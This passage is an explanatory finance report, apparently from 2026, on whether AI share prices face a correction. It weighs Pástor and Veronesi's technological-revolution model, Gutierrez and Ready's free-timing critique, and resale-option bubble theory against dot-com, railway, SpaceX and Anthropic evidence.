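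These simulations fix the date of the decision in advance. Pástor and Veronesi found a similar but slightly weaker pattern in market-to-book ratios when the investor could choose the date. But Gutierrez and Ready found that share prices themselves do not fall in that version.

### Why the investor never expects the fall

The investor in the model never expects share prices to fall. Prices always allow for a fair return, and the average return across all 50,000 runs equals the return the investor expected. The boom and bust appear only in the average of the runs that ended in adoption.

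In the illustration with 2 points of uncertainty, suppose that adoption and rejection are equally likely just before the decision. The share will be worth $63 if the old economy adopts the technology and $107 if it does not, an average of $85. Investors want a premium for the risk, so the share trades a little below $85 and they expect a small gain. Someone who later studies only the technologies that were adopted will see a drop to $63 every time, and may wonder why investors ignored such an obvious danger.

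The earlier rise in prices is also a pattern seen in hindsight, among technologies that were eventually adopted. The old economy adopts a technology only after its estimated gain has risen a long way, so the adopted technologies are those that had an unusual run of good news. Investors at the time did not know that the good news would continue.

Economic historians face the same problem when they study railways and the internet, which are famous because they transformed the economy. Pástor and Veronesi cite airships as a technology that survived only on a small scale. Investors in 2026 do not yet know whether AI will transform the economy, which limits the model's use in forecasting.

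Advisor Perspectives draws a weaker conclusion, that the valuation ratios of AI shares will fall as AI's economic importance becomes clearer. That could happen without any loss to shareholders. If earnings double while the share price rises by half, the price-to-earnings ratio falls by a quarter.

### Internet shares from 1992 to 2005

Pástor and Veronesi compare the six-year version of the model with US share prices during the spread of the internet. They use the Nasdaq index to represent the new economy and shares on two older exchanges, the NYSE and AMEX, to represent the old economy.

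| | Model, average six-year revolution | US data |
|---|---|---|
| Beta of the new economy | Falls from 0.9 to 0.7, then rises to 1.65 | Fell from about 1.2 to 1.0, then rose to 2.0 between 1997 and mid-2002 |
| New-economy share prices | Rise fivefold, then halve | Rose fourfold from 1996 to March 2000, then lost about three-quarters by October 2002 |
| Fall in market-to-book ratio | 4.5 in 2.7 years | 5.3 in 2.7 years, from 8.5 to 3.2 |
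| Peak volatility, new economy | Over 65% a year | 47% a year |
| Peak volatility, old economy | 38% a year | 21% a year |

The model matches the direction of each change and comes close on the market-to-book ratio, but it is less accurate about the size of the other changes. Nasdaq shares fell further than in the average simulated revolution, even though volatility was much lower than in the model.

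The rise in beta is the most useful evidence because the model requires systematic risk to increase. Pástor and Veronesi argue that investors' mistakes are unlikely to be the full explanation, because theories based on such mistakes usually leave no role for systematic risk. But each of their beta estimates covers about two years of returns, so the peak in mid-2002 reflects returns during the collapse and does not show that beta had already risen when prices began to fall.

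The date of adoption is also uncertain. Pástor and Veronesi conclude that large-scale adoption of the internet was complete by 2002, mainly because beta and volatility peaked and share prices reached their lowest point that year. The model is supposed to explain these same patterns, so they can't independently confirm the date.

Productivity data offer a separate test of when large-scale adoption of the internet began, with mixed results. A three-year average of US total factor productivity growth rose from 1 per cent a year in 2002 to 2.5 per cent in 2004 and 2005, which fits adoption in 2002. But labour productivity sped up much earlier. Pástor and Veronesi quote a speech by Ben Bernanke, then chair of the Federal Reserve, according to which it grew by about 1.5 per cent a year until 1995 and by about 2.5 per cent from 1995 to 2000. If the internet caused that acceleration, large-scale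 adoption was under way while Nasdaq prices were still rising.

### Railway shares before the Civil War

The dot-com boom partly inspired the model, so Pástor and Veronesi also tested it on the early American railways, whose share prices nobody seemed to have analysed. In the 1830s and 1840s, it was far from obvious that railways would dominate transport. Canals were cheaper, and some critics feared that sparks from the engines would set fire to buildings and fields.

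Railways then spread quickly, from 9,021 miles of line in 1850 to 30,626 in 1860. The first railway bridge across the Mississippi opened the way west in 1856. Pástor and Veronesi place large-scale adoption around 1857, and they find share prices that broadly match the model:

- Railway share prices fell by 58 per cent between June 1853 and October 1857, while other share prices fell by 34 per cent.
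- The estimated beta of railway shares rose from about 0.2 in 1850 to about 1.8 in 1856, then dropped to about 1.0 after 1857.
- The price of railway shares fell from 24.9 times their yearly dividends in 1846 to 6.5 times in 1857. For other shares the ratio fell from 14.0 to 9.1.

The data are sparse. No month before 1848 has usable returns for more than five railway companies, and Pástor and Veronesi filled some gaps in the price records by interpolation. Each beta estimate uses only 36 monthly returns, so the margins of error are wide.

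A banking panic in October 1857 could also explain the fall. Pástor and Veronesi reply that share prices were already falling and interest rates rising months earlier, as the economist Frederic Mishkin had shown. But a general rise in interest rates only weakly supports their model, because in the model the riskless rate stays at zero and only the risk premium rises. Mishkin's more relevant finding is that yields on low-quality bonds rose well above those on high-quality bonds. This suggests that investors were demanding a higher return for bearing risk, though the banks' troubles could also have caused it.

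### Companies that invested in AI

The clearest evidence on AI comes from companies that hired AI specialists before the current boom. *Artificial Intelligence and Firms' Systematic Risk* (Babina, Fedyk and colleagues, 2023) uses employees' résumés and job advertisements to measure how much US companies invested in AI between 2010 and 2018, and compares this with the change in each company's beta over the same years.

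Companies that invested more in AI became more sensitive to the market. A one-standard-deviation increase in the growth of AI workers' share of a company's workforce was associated with a 0.05 rise in its beta. Total volatility did not change noticeably, so risk seems to have shifted from idiosyncratic to systematic, as in the 2009 model. Investment in robotics and other information technology had no such effect.

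The change is small. If the average share earns a premium of 3.7 points, an extra 0.05 of beta raises the required return by less than 0.2 points. A share with a $1 dividend, 5 per cent growth and a 9 per cent discount rate would then fall in price from $25 to about $24. The effect on prices could be even smaller, because beta rose mostly on days when the market did well, and investors mainly want compensation for holding shares that fall with the market. The study also covers the years before generative AI, when much less of the economy depended on the technology.

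Babina and colleagues note that investor behaviour could also raise beta. If investors move money in and out of AI companies together, the shares will move together whatever happens to the underlying businesses. Their tests suggest this was not the main cause in 2010–2018, since the betas of companies investing in AI rose just as much when measured against companies that did not. But such flows could matter more in a boom, so a rising beta alone would not prove the rational explanation.

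Market structure may matter too. Pástor and Veronesi cite a study by Hoberg and Phillips of US industry booms between 1972 and 2004. It found strong support for the model's predictions about risk in competitive industries but not in concentrated ones. Much of the AI boom's value is in a few very large companies.

### How AI differs from the model's new economy

In the model, the new economy is too small to affect anyone's wealth until adoption. But AI companies already made up about half of the S&P 500 by value in June 2026. Their failure would seriously hurt anyone who owned the index, even if most other companies had barely started to use AI. Some of the shift from idiosyncratic to systematic risk may therefore have happened already, because the boom made these companies so large.

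Investment spending creates a similar link. The model has no investment boom, because trying out the technology takes only a negligible amount of capital. Pástor and Veronesi acknowledge this gap. They note that companies laid far too much optical fibre in the 1990s, and accept that irrational investors may have contributed to both the overbuilding and the rise and fall in share prices. In the present boom, a failure of AI would reduce the sales of the companies that supply the data centres as well as the share prices of those that build them.

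If AI risk has already become partly systematic, investors should demand a higher premium for it. Yet in 2026 the Federal Reserve's estimate of the premium on US shares was unusually low. Investors may still be underestimating how much of their wealth depends on AI. If so, the premium could rise sharply when they notice, and share prices would fall. The investor in the 2009 model never makes that mistake, so the behavioural explanation would account for part of such a fall.

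## The objection that rising risk comes too gradually to cause a fall

The fall in share prices in Pástor and Veronesi's 2009 model depends on the simplifying assumption that the economy decides once, on a date fixed in advance, whether to adopt the new technology. In March 2026, Gutierrez and Ready reran the original code and found that if the economy can adopt whenever it is best to do so, share prices rise all the way to adoption, without falling. This directly challenges the rational half of the ECB economists' case for expecting a correction.

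Pástor and Veronesi had also modelled free timing and reported that it didn't affect their conclusions. But for that version they showed only volatility and market-to-book ratios, which do rise and then fall. Gutierrez and Ready reproduced the ratios, then calculated shareholders' earnings and found that shareholders made money on average throughout.

### How a valuation ratio can fall while the price rises

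A market-to-book ratio, like a price-to-earnings ratio, can fall without any loss to shareholders if the business grows fast enough. This happens in the free-timing version. By the time of adoption, a long run of good results has left the new companies with unusually high profits and fast-growing book value. Investors know that such profits will drift back towards normal, so they expect the ratio to decline, and they lose nothing when it does. With a preset date, the ratio falls because of unexpected news, and investors lose money.

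A company's price-to-earnings ratio can fall a long way during a boom. In late June 2026, Nvidia traded at 18 times forward earnings, its lowest multiple since 2018 and half its ten-year average, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Chip Stocks’ Best Quarter Ever Is Ending With Some Wild Swings* (2026). The objection is compatible with such falls, because it applies only to the claim that adoption will make shareholders poorer.

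### Why the timing of adoption matters

In the model, a new-economy share is worth most if the economy will never adopt the technology and least if it adopts today, because early adoption gives the technology's risk more time to affect everyone's wealth. Gutierrez and Ready derive an approximation that places the actual price M between these extremes:

**log M ≈ w × log M(never) + (1 − w) × log M(now)**

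Here w is the expected wait until adoption, as a fraction of the time left in the model's 30 years. If adoption never happens, the wait counts as all of that time. In the previous section's illustration, the share was worth $107 without adoption and $63 with it. If investors expect adoption halfway through the remaining time, w is one half and the share is worth about $82.

The logs of the two extreme prices differ by γA₂²σ̂², the same gap as before, so the formula can also take this form:

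**log M ≈ log M(now) + w × γA₂²σ̂²**

Good news raises M(now) by raising expected profits, but it also shortens the expected wait, which reduces w. The price falls only if the wait shortens a lot.

The table applies the approximation to news that arrives two years before a preset decision, using Pástor and Veronesi's main parameters. In each row, the news raises the technology's estimated productivity gain by one percentage point a year. Results that good would also raise current profits, and the higher estimate and higher profits would together add about 66 per cent to the price if the discount rate stayed the same. The last row instead assumes that the decision can come at any time and that the adoption threshold falls by an illustrative half a point a year.

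| Timing | Estimated gain | Expected wait | Effect of the discount rate | Change in price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preset date | Rises from 2 to 3 points | Falls from 22.6 to 19.4 years | −25% | +24% |
| Preset date | Rises from 3 to 4 points | Falls from 19.4 to 11.2 years | −53% | −21% |
| Free | Rises by 1 point | Falls by 2 years | −17% | +38% |

If the date of the adoption decision is preset, early news hardly affects the expected wait, because adoption remains unlikely whatever the news is. Close to the date, a little good news can change the expected outcome from no adoption to immediate adoption. The discount rate then jumps, and the price falls even though the news was good.

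With free timing, the investor adopts as soon as the estimated gain reaches a threshold, and the threshold itself usually declines over the years. As investors learn about the technology, less uncertainty remains, so they need less compensation for risk and have less reason to wait for more evidence. (The cost of conversion works the other way, since there is less time left to recover it, but this effect is usually smaller.)

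If the estimate is 3 points below a threshold that falls by half a point a year, the expected wait is six years. One point of good news reduces the wait to four years, and another to two. Each point has the same effect however close adoption is, so the discount rate rises steadily and higher profits outweigh the increase throughout.

Pástor and Veronesi had seen one sign of this. In their preset version, volatility spikes just before the decision, and they traced the spike to runs in which the estimate was close to the threshold and the chance of adoption swung widely. They noted that the spike disappears when timing is free, but did not report that the fall in share prices disappears too.

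### How general the result is

Gutierrez and Ready repeated the comparison for all 16 combinations of high and low values of four parameters: risk aversion, the conversion cost, the noise in the new companies' profits, and the speed at which profits return to normal. Prices rose and fell in all 16 cases with a preset date and in none with free timing. With free timing, prices did not fall even when the technology was so good that the economy adopted it unusually early.

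A fall can still occur with free timing under extreme assumptions. Gutierrez and Ready raised risk aversion from 4 to 10 and made profits return to normal faster, so that half of any surprise disappears within six months, rather than roughly two years as in the main version. Investors then learn very quickly. Adoption after two or three years carries much more risk than adoption a few years later, so news that brings adoption forward raises the discount rate sharply.

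Even then, prices fell only if the technology's true gain was at least four standard deviations above what investors first expected, which has a probability of about 1 in 30,000. In the average adoption, prices did not fall noticeably. Fast adoption alone did not make prices fall. With the original risk aversion and the same fast learning, the economy adopted the very best technologies within about a year, but prices still rose throughout.

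I expect free timing to describe most technologies better than a single preset vote does, but some decisions about AI could come on a set date. If a court or legislature were due to decide whether companies may use AI in most of their work, the expected wait could jump on the day of the decision.

Pástor and Veronesi also suggest that adoption might spread from firm to firm, with the share of adopters replacing the probability of adoption. A gradual spread would probably support the objection, since there would be no single moment at which adoption occurs. They do not appear to have published a reply to Gutierrez and Ready.

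### Profits during the dot-com collapse

Under the 2009 mechanism, share prices should fall shortly before adoption, while profits and profit forecasts are still rising. Gutierrez and Ready looked for this unusual pattern in the dot-com years. They took the 20% of Nasdaq companies with the highest price-to-sales ratios at the end of 1996 and followed their earnings as a percentage of book value until 2002, using both analysts' year-ahead forecasts and actual results.

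Profitability fell along with share prices on both measures. It fell far more than at companies on the older exchanges, and did so before mid-2002, when Pástor and Veronesi think large-scale adoption was complete. In their earlier paper on the Nasdaq, they described the decline in its companies' profits in 2000 and 2001 as unprecedented.

Profits could have fallen even if the news about the internet was good. Investors could have learned that the internet was very productive but that Nasdaq companies would keep little of the benefit, as in the variant of the 2009 model in which the extra profits eventually go to workers. But then lower expected profits would explain at least part of the fall in share prices, and it would be hard to show that a higher discount rate was also needed.

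None of this affects the convexity argument, which fits the dot-com collapse better than the 2009 mechanism does because it allows profits and prices to fall together.

### AI companies' profits up to 2025

To study the AI boom, Gutierrez and Ready used the companies held by the five largest AI-focused exchange-traded funds. The share prices and profitability of these companies rose together between October 2022 and December 2025, and both rose much more than those of companies on the older exchanges. They cite a survey in which about 70 per cent of firms were actively incorporating AI, and argue that good news should already have begun to lower AI share prices if the 2009 mechanism were at work.

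This evidence is weaker than the dot-com evidence. The funds' holdings date from January 2026, so the sample probably favours companies that had done well, although Gutierrez and Ready got similar results with other groups of shares. Adoption is also hard to measure, because a firm that uses a chatbot for some of its correspondence counts as an adopter in a survey even though its profits may barely depend on AI. If large-scale adoption was still years away in 2025, the 2009 model also predicts that prices and profits would have been rising together.

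Chip shares did fall in July 2026 while profits were booming. The sell-off removed $2.2 trillion from the value of the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, according to Fortune (2026). The fall could reflect a higher discount rate, but there are simpler explanations. Fortune quoted an investor who thought the "earnings explosion" could not last, and lower expected profits would reduce share prices even if the discount rate stayed the same. MSCI's *Markets in Focus* (2026) describes hedge funds unwinding crowded positions and reducing their borrowing, which can push prices down without any change in the outlook for AI.

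### Whether AI shares' beta had risen by September 2026

Beta is another way to choose between the two versions of the model. Pástor and Veronesi measure the beta of new-economy shares against old-economy shares. It dips before it doubles because good news about the technology at first raises the price of new-economy shares and lowers the price of old-economy shares, but later lowers both, so they move together. With free timing, good news never lowers the price of new-economy shares, so beta no longer has this reason to rise.

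A large rise in AI shares' beta would therefore favour the 2009 mechanism. The Nasdaq's beta did double between 1997 and 2002, and Gutierrez and Ready do not explain why.

Most published betas compare a share with a whole index, which is misleading when AI companies make up half of that index. Suppose AI shares and other shares each make up half of an index and move independently, and AI shares are twice as volatile. AI shares then have a beta of 1.6 against the index, and the others have a beta of 0.4. Yet the beta of AI shares against the other shares is zero. So MSCI's report that beta was high in almost every part of the AI sector in July 2026 does not show that AI's risk had spread to the rest of the economy.

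The same problem affects a finding in *We found the AI factor (and it was there all along)*, by Serfaty and Francis (2026) of SimCorp, which sells risk models to investors. Since mid-June 2026, a pattern of price movements shared by AI hardware companies has explained more of the variance of the Russell 1000, an index of large US companies, than the pattern analysts usually treat as "the market". Anyone who owned the index has therefore been heavily exposed to AI, but possibly only because AI companies have become so large and volatile.

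Comparisons with other shares suggest the opposite. Capital Group's *How AI is reshaping U.S. equity markets* (2026) reports that the correlation between the seven biggest technology companies and an equal-weighted version of the S&P 500 was close to 100 per cent in the second half of 2025 but had turned negative by the end of March 2026. According to MarketWatch's *The Number of 'negative-Beta' Stocks in the S&P 500* (2026), 121 members of the S&P 500, including Walmart, ExxonMobil and Johnson & Johnson, had a negative beta against the index over the six months to 31 July, the most since at least 1990.

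Julian Emanuel of Evercore ISI, the investment firm that did the count, thinks the market has split into AI shares and the rest. Investors may be moving money between the two groups or expecting AI to damage some of the other businesses. But the count is an imperfect guide to AI shares' own beta. It last peaked in early 2001, when the Nasdaq's beta was still rising to 2.0.

Stock returns are also inconclusive. In *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026) measured how closely companies' share prices followed weekly growth in the use of AI models. Between January 2024 and April 2026, shares in the most exposed fifth of companies returned 0.6 percentage points a week more than shares in the least exposed fifth. Borri and colleagues consider this consistent with the 2009 model, but they say investors may instead have raised their forecasts of these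 companies' profits.

The second reading is more convincing, because 0.6 points a week compounds to about 37 per cent a year, roughly ten times an ordinary risk premium on shares. A rise in the required return would also have lowered the share prices of exposed companies at first, but they mostly rose over these two years.

By September 2026, AI shares showed no clear sign of moving more closely with the rest of the market. If the 2009 model is right, the AI revolution was still at an early stage, and the discount-rate effect had not yet been properly tested.

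## Overconfident investors, disagreement and the hope of reselling

A share can trade above what any investor thinks its profits are worth if investors disagree, pessimists cannot easily bet against it, and owners expect to sell it later to someone more optimistic. This argument assumes that investors are too sure of their own opinions, but not that they are too optimistic on average. The behavioural explanation of the AI boom rests partly on this argument and partly on the claim that most investors are too optimistic.

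In *Speculation, Trading, and Bubbles* (2014), the economist José Scheinkman observed that bubbles tend to come with unusually heavy trading and often end when the supply of the asset grows. Models of disagreement can account for both patterns, whereas the rational models leave out trading. Pástor and Veronesi's 2009 model, for example, has only one investor, so nobody ever trades.

### How pessimists drop out of the price

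An investor who thinks a share is too expensive can sell it short, which means borrowing it, selling it and hoping to buy it back for less before returning it. The lender charges a fee, and the short seller's loss has no limit if the price keeps rising. Many institutions never do it. *Asset Float and Speculative Bubbles* (Hong, Scheinkman and Xiong, 2005) cites evidence that about 70 per cent of US mutual funds state in regulatory filings that they may not sell short. It also reports that 79 per cent of equity funds do not use derivatives, another way to bet on a fall.

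The economist Edward Miller argued in 1977 that if pessimists can't sell a share short, the most they can do is avoid it, so the price depends on the people who still want it. Suppose optimists think a share is worth $120 and pessimists think $80. If both groups could trade freely, the price would settle near $100. If the pessimists can only stay away, and the optimists can easily afford every share, the price will be close to $120.

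Small disagreements do not have this effect. *Heterogeneous Beliefs, Speculation and Trading in Financial Markets* (Scheinkman and Xiong, 2004) explains that investors want some compensation for risk, so the price is normally a little below the average opinion of a share's value. Mild pessimists therefore still own some shares and do not want to sell short.

### Paying for the chance to resell

In Miller's model, a share's price never exceeds what the optimists think the share is worth. Michael Harrison and David Kreps showed in 1978 that the price can be higher than that when buyers consider who they might later sell to.

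Suppose two groups of investors each value a share at $100 today. Tomorrow each group will independently value it at either $120 or $80, with equal probability. Nobody can sell short, and either group can afford all the shares. The example ignores interest and risk.

| Owner's valuation tomorrow | Other group's valuation | What the owner does | Value to the owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| $120 | $120 | Keeps or sells | $120 |
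| $120 | $80 | Keeps | $120 |
| $80 | $120 | Sells | $120 |
| $80 | $80 | Keeps or sells | $80 |

The four outcomes are equally likely and average $110, so buyers will pay $110 today, although nobody thinks the company's profits are worth more than $100. The extra $10 is the value of the resale option, and all of it comes from the one-in-four chance that the owner turns pessimistic while the other group turns optimistic. The owner can then sell the share for $40 more than they think it is worth.

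The resale option is worth more when the groups disagree more. If each group will value the share at $150 or $50 tomorrow, today's price is $125. The option is also worth more when there are more chances to resell. If each group will value the share at $120 or $80 tomorrow, and that valuation will rise or fall by another $20 the day after, today's price is $115 instead of $110, because tomorrow's buyer may also pay for the chance to resell.

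If investors stop disagreeing, so that the two valuations always move together, the price returns to $100. That is a fall of 9 per cent from $110, or 20 per cent from $125, without any news about profits. Neither the convexity argument nor the 2009 model allows for such a fall.

A wider range of possible outcomes raises both the resale option and the option value of uncertainty, so the two are easy to confuse. The option value of uncertainty is part of fundamental value and raises a share's price even when all investors agree. The resale option exists only when investors disagree, and it pushes the price above fundamental value, which theorists call a bubble. Extreme uncertainty about AI is therefore compatible with either explanation, and trading volume and the cost of short selling are more useful for telling them apart.

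### Why overconfident investors keep disagreeing

Harrison and Kreps did not explain why investors disagree, but the disagreement needs an explanation. Rational investors who start from the same beliefs should not trade on private information, because an offer to sell would make the buyer suspect bad news. Economists have proved several versions of this result, known as no-trade theorems.

In *Overconfidence and Speculative Bubbles* (2002, published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2003), Scheinkman and Xiong derive the disagreement from overconfidence. In their model, two groups of investors see the same company dividends and the same two streams of news, but each group overestimates the accuracy of a different stream. With AI, for example, one group might put too much trust in surveys of how many firms use it, and the other in chip designers' order books. Each group knows that the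 other disagrees, thinks the other is wrong, and hopes to profit from the other's mistakes.

If trading is free, owners sell as soon as the other group's valuation overtakes their own. Two valuations that have just crossed will usually cross again many times, so the shares change hands constantly. Each sale earns the seller almost nothing, but sales are so frequent that the option to resell is valuable. The overpricing increases with investors' overconfidence and with uncertainty about the business. More news can increase it too, because it gives investors more to disagree about.

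Higher trading costs reduce trading much more than they reduce overpricing. Using plausible numbers, Scheinkman and Xiong estimate that a tax of more than 1 per cent on each trade would shrink the bubble by only about 10 per cent. Owners would sell less often, but they would wait for bigger disagreements and gain more from each sale.

Rational investors may not correct the price either. An overconfident owner underestimates how much opinions will change and so undervalues the option to resell the share. A rational investor with the same dividend forecast would therefore pay more for it.

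### Why a small float enlarges the overpricing

When a company lists its shares on a stock exchange, its founders, staff and early investors usually agree not to sell for a time. These lock-ups traditionally last about six months and leave the company with a small float, meaning few shares available to trade. Hong, Scheinkman and Xiong explained in the *Journal of Finance* in 2006 why a small float makes the overpricing worse.

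The resale example assumed that either group would happily own every share. Hong and colleagues assume instead that investors want a lower price for taking on more risk. If nobody can sell short, the price depends on how far apart the two groups' valuations are:

**Gap larger than D: price = optimists' valuation − D**

**Gap of D or less: price = average valuation − D/2**

D is the discount that one group would want for holding the whole float alone. It equals Q/(ητ), where Q is the float, η is each group's capacity to bear risk, and τ measures how certain investors are of their valuations. If both groups own shares, they split the risk and the discount is half as large.

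The table uses valuations of $120 and $80, as in the resale example. The overpricing is the price with a ban on short selling minus the price without one. The last column shows half the overpricing, because there is a one-half chance that the groups will disagree tomorrow.

| Float | D | Price if nobody can sell short | Price if everyone can | Overpricing | Resale option today |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
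| Negligible | $0 | $120 | $100 | $20 | $10 |
| Small | $10 | $110 | $95 | $15 | $7.50 |
| Twice as large | $20 | $100 | $90 | $10 | $5 |
| Four times as large | $40 | $80 | $80 | $0 | $0 |

A larger float lowers the price partly because investors have more risk to bear, which would happen even without a bubble. It also makes it harder for optimists to hold all the shares. Once the float is four times as large, the price is low enough for pessimists to buy, and the limit on short selling no longer matters. The result depends on the ratio of float to risk-bearing capacity, so even a very large float can be small relative to the risk that a large group of optimistic buyers can bear.

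Share prices tend to fall on the day a lock-up ends, even though the company publishes the date in advance. In the model, each group believes that the insiders share its opinion and will keep many of their shares. The optimists therefore expect to share the risk with them, and bid higher beforehand. But the insiders judge the news correctly, so they sell more than the optimists expected and the price falls. In *The Expiration of IPO Share Lockups* (2001), Laura Field and Gordon Hanka found an average fall of 1.5 per cent over three days, far too small to count as a crash.

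### Internet shares and the end of the selling bans

Internet shares in the late 1990s fit this account well in some respects. In February 2000, about 400 internet companies made up 6 per cent of the value of the US stock market but 20 per cent of its trading volume, according to figures from Eli Ofek and Matthew Richardson cited by Hong and colleagues. Relative to their value, internet shares therefore traded about four times as much as other shares. By the end of the year, they had fallen nearly 70 per cent from their peak and much of the trading had stopped.

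The supply of tradable shares was growing at the same time. When a company listed, temporary bans typically stopped insiders from selling about 80 per cent of its shares, and many of these bans ended within a few months of each other. The value of internet shares that investors could trade rose from $70 billion at the start of November 1999 to over $270 billion at the end of April 2000.

The case of Palm, a maker of hand-held computers, shows that some of these prices were wrong. In March 2000 its parent company, 3Com, sold about 5 per cent of Palm to the public and kept nearly all the rest. Palm's share price implied that 3Com's stake in Palm was worth more than all of 3Com. No growth forecast could justify both prices. Scheinkman and Xiong's explanation is that investors disagreed more about Palm than about 3Com, so Palm's shares carried a larger resale option.

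The evidence that lock-ups caused the general collapse is weaker. Internet share prices kept rising for about four of the six months in which the float grew so fast. Measuring the float in dollars also overstates its growth, because its dollar value rises with share prices. Paul Schultz's *Downward-Sloping Demand Curves, the Supply of Shares, and the Collapse of Internet Stock Prices* (2008) concludes that the extra supply explains too little of the fall, because internet shares fell whether or not their own lock-ups had just ended.

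Hong and colleagues have a partial answer, because their model treats the whole internet sector as one asset. If investors saw internet shares as interchangeable, insiders selling one company's shares could have lowered the price of the others. That is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test, because researchers can no longer refute it by comparing companies.

Pessimists may also have had more ways to bet against internet shares than the theory assumes. Robert Battalio and Paul Schultz found in *Options and the Bubble* (2006) that investors could have bet against them cheaply through options, which give the holder the right to buy or sell a share at a fixed price. But most funds avoided derivatives, including options, so the opportunity may have made little difference.

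The resale option can disappear without any news about profits, but Gutierrez and Ready found that Nasdaq companies' profits were also falling in 2000. Fading disagreement may have added to the fall in share prices, but it was not the only cause.

### How a fall brings out pessimists' information

The resale option explains how a price can become too high, but not why it would fall suddenly. Harrison Hong and Jeremy Stein offered a reason in *Differences of Opinion, Short-Sales Constraints, and Market Crashes* (2003). Pessimists who stay out of the market keep their information out of the price, and some of that information emerges only when the price falls.

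Suppose a share is worth the average of two groups' estimates. The optimists' estimate is $120. The pessimists' estimate is equally likely to be $50, $70 or $90, but nobody can tell which, because the pessimists would own no shares in any of these cases. Other traders, who are fully rational and can sell short, assume the average of those three figures, $70, and so price the share at $95.

Bad news then cuts the optimists' estimate to $100. By itself, this should lower the price by $10, to $85. But if the pessimists' estimate is $90, they will start buying once the price drops below that level. Two things can happen:

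- The pessimists buy. Traders learn that their estimate is $90 and value the share at $95, so the price recovers completely.
- The pessimists stay away. Traders learn that their estimate is only $50 or $70, and the price falls to $80.

The second outcome is twice as likely. News that should lower the price by $10 then lowers it by $15, because the lack of buyers is itself bad news. If the optimists instead raise their estimate to $140, the price rises to $105 and traders learn nothing new about the pessimists. Sudden large moves are therefore more often falls than rises, and a large fall may follow fairly minor news.

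In this model the share is not overpriced on average, because the rational traders allow for the pessimists they can't see. The model explains how prices fall rather than how bubbles form. The mechanism it describes could steepen a fall that began for rational reasons, such as a rise in the discount rate.

In *Disagreement and the Stock Market* (2007), Hong and Stein argued that economists should treat heavy trading as a central fact about markets and a sign of disagreement. They had already found, with Joseph Chen, that shares were more prone to sharp falls after six months of unusually heavy trading.

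### Float and selling bans at SpaceX and Anthropic

The largest listings of 2026 had small floats, as the internet companies did. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and AI company, began trading on 12 June after selling about 4 per cent of its shares, according to the trading platform Webull. Its float was about 640 million shares.

Shares in Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, began trading on 19 November. According to Anthropic (2026), the offering comprised 1.127 billion shares, and seven companies, including Nvidia, Google and Microsoft, bought another 313 million privately. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) calculates from the prospectus that the public offering was about 8.4 per cent of the company. Lee (2026), in *앤트로픽 상장 구조, 보호예수 해제 전에 읽을 숫자 5개*, puts it at 8.6 per cent, using a slightly lower count of total shares. Current and former staff could also sell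 up to 315 million shares on the first day, so close to 11 per cent of the company was free to trade.

Both companies release the remaining shares in stages instead of all at once after 180 days. Companies do this partly to steady the share price and partly to treat staff, early investors and executives differently, according to BNN Bloomberg (2026). The percentages for SpaceX refer to the shares covered by its staged release.

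| | SpaceX | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Offer price | $135 | $83 |
| First release after listing | 6 August 2026: about 912 million shares | 15 December 2026: up to 303 million |
| Next releases | 7% each on 20 August, 9 and 24 September, and 9 and 24 October | Up to 303 million on 5 January 2027, then 353 million each on 19 January and 2 February |
| Largest early release | 28%, after third-quarter results | About 1.7 billion, after results for 2026 |
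| Later releases | Remaining staff shares on 8 December 2026; institutions from February to August 2027 | About every two weeks after each earnings report |

Lee notes that published schedules give different dates for Anthropic's fourth release. Musk's roughly 6.4 billion SpaceX shares all become free to sell together after 366 days, in June 2027 (Fortune, 2026). Nearly 6 billion other shares will be released between the August release and then, according to Webull's *Elon Musk Can't Sell SpaceX Stock Until June 2027*.

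The August release was a good test of the float theory because it more than doubled SpaceX's float in one day. The result was mixed. *SpaceX shares rise even as company insiders get a chance to sell* (Condon, 2026) reports that the shares fell nearly 14 per cent on 5 August, the day before the release, but were up 2.5 per cent by noon on the day itself. Investors seem to have sold in advance, which makes sense because they knew the release date. SpaceX had also just reported its first quarterly results, which included a big increase in AI spending, so the release may not have caused the whole fall.

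By 12 August SpaceX shares had risen nearly 35 per cent in a few weeks, according to Terzo (2026) in *Are SpaceX Shares at the Beginning of a Trillion-Dollar Short Squeeze?*. A lasting rise after such a large increase in the float would be hard to reconcile with the model. It would suggest that investors had overestimated how much insiders would sell, whereas Hong and colleagues assume that investors underestimate it.

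Anthropic's share release on 15 December will be a smaller test than SpaceX's because it will add at most about 21 per cent to the shares already free to trade, compared with roughly 140 per cent at SpaceX. But by early February, the four scheduled releases could nearly double the tradable shares, from about 1.44 billion to 2.75 billion.

### How easily pessimists can sell new AI shares short

A small float inflates the price only if pessimists can't sell short, and in SpaceX's case they could. The day after the listing, short sellers had borrowed 18.6 million shares, according to EquiLend's *SpaceX Bears Breach Orbit* (2026). By 10 July they had borrowed 211.6 million. The cost of borrowing had risen quickly but was still only 1.5 per cent a year.

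Pessimists had made a very large bet, though estimates of its size vary. In mid-July the data firm S3 Partners put it at about 30 per cent of the float, according to 李's *10天借出10%股份！空头猛扑SpaceX*. A few days later another firm, Ortex, counted about 360 million shares on loan, or 56 per cent of the float, according to Reuters' *Short sellers notch US$15.5 billion profit as SpaceX shares slide* (2026).

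SpaceX's share price peaked at $225.64 within days of the listing, when few people had sold it short, and fell below the $135 offer price as short selling increased. That sequence looks like Miller's theory at work. But according to EquiLend, short sellers were using only 22 per cent of the shares available to borrow on the day after the listing, so most pessimists who stayed out at that point did not do so for lack of shares.

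Terzo reports that short interest, the number of shares sold short as a percentage of the float, later fell from 34 to 11 per cent. Most of the fall came from the float more than doubling, rather than from pessimists closing their positions. If short sellers had kept the same positions, short interest would still have dropped to about 14 per cent.

CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, is a better example of a company whose shares pessimists could not easily bet against. After its listing in March 2025, short sellers paid more than 150 per cent a year to borrow its shares, according to AllMind AI's *CoreWeave shares surge amid short sellers' pain*, an automated news summary. At that rate, borrowing a share for six months costs 75 per cent of its value, so a short seller would lose money even if the price fell by half in that time. The shares had risen 287 per cent since the listing.

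Investors who were pessimistic about Anthropic had several ways to bet against its shares almost immediately. On 22 November, three days after trading began, *How to Short Anthropic (ANT)* (2026), from the fund company Leverage Shares by Themes, was promoting two funds designed to gain when Anthropic's share price falls and explaining how to use short sales and put options. Such funds are convenient for small investors, but they do not show that the shares were cheap to borrow.

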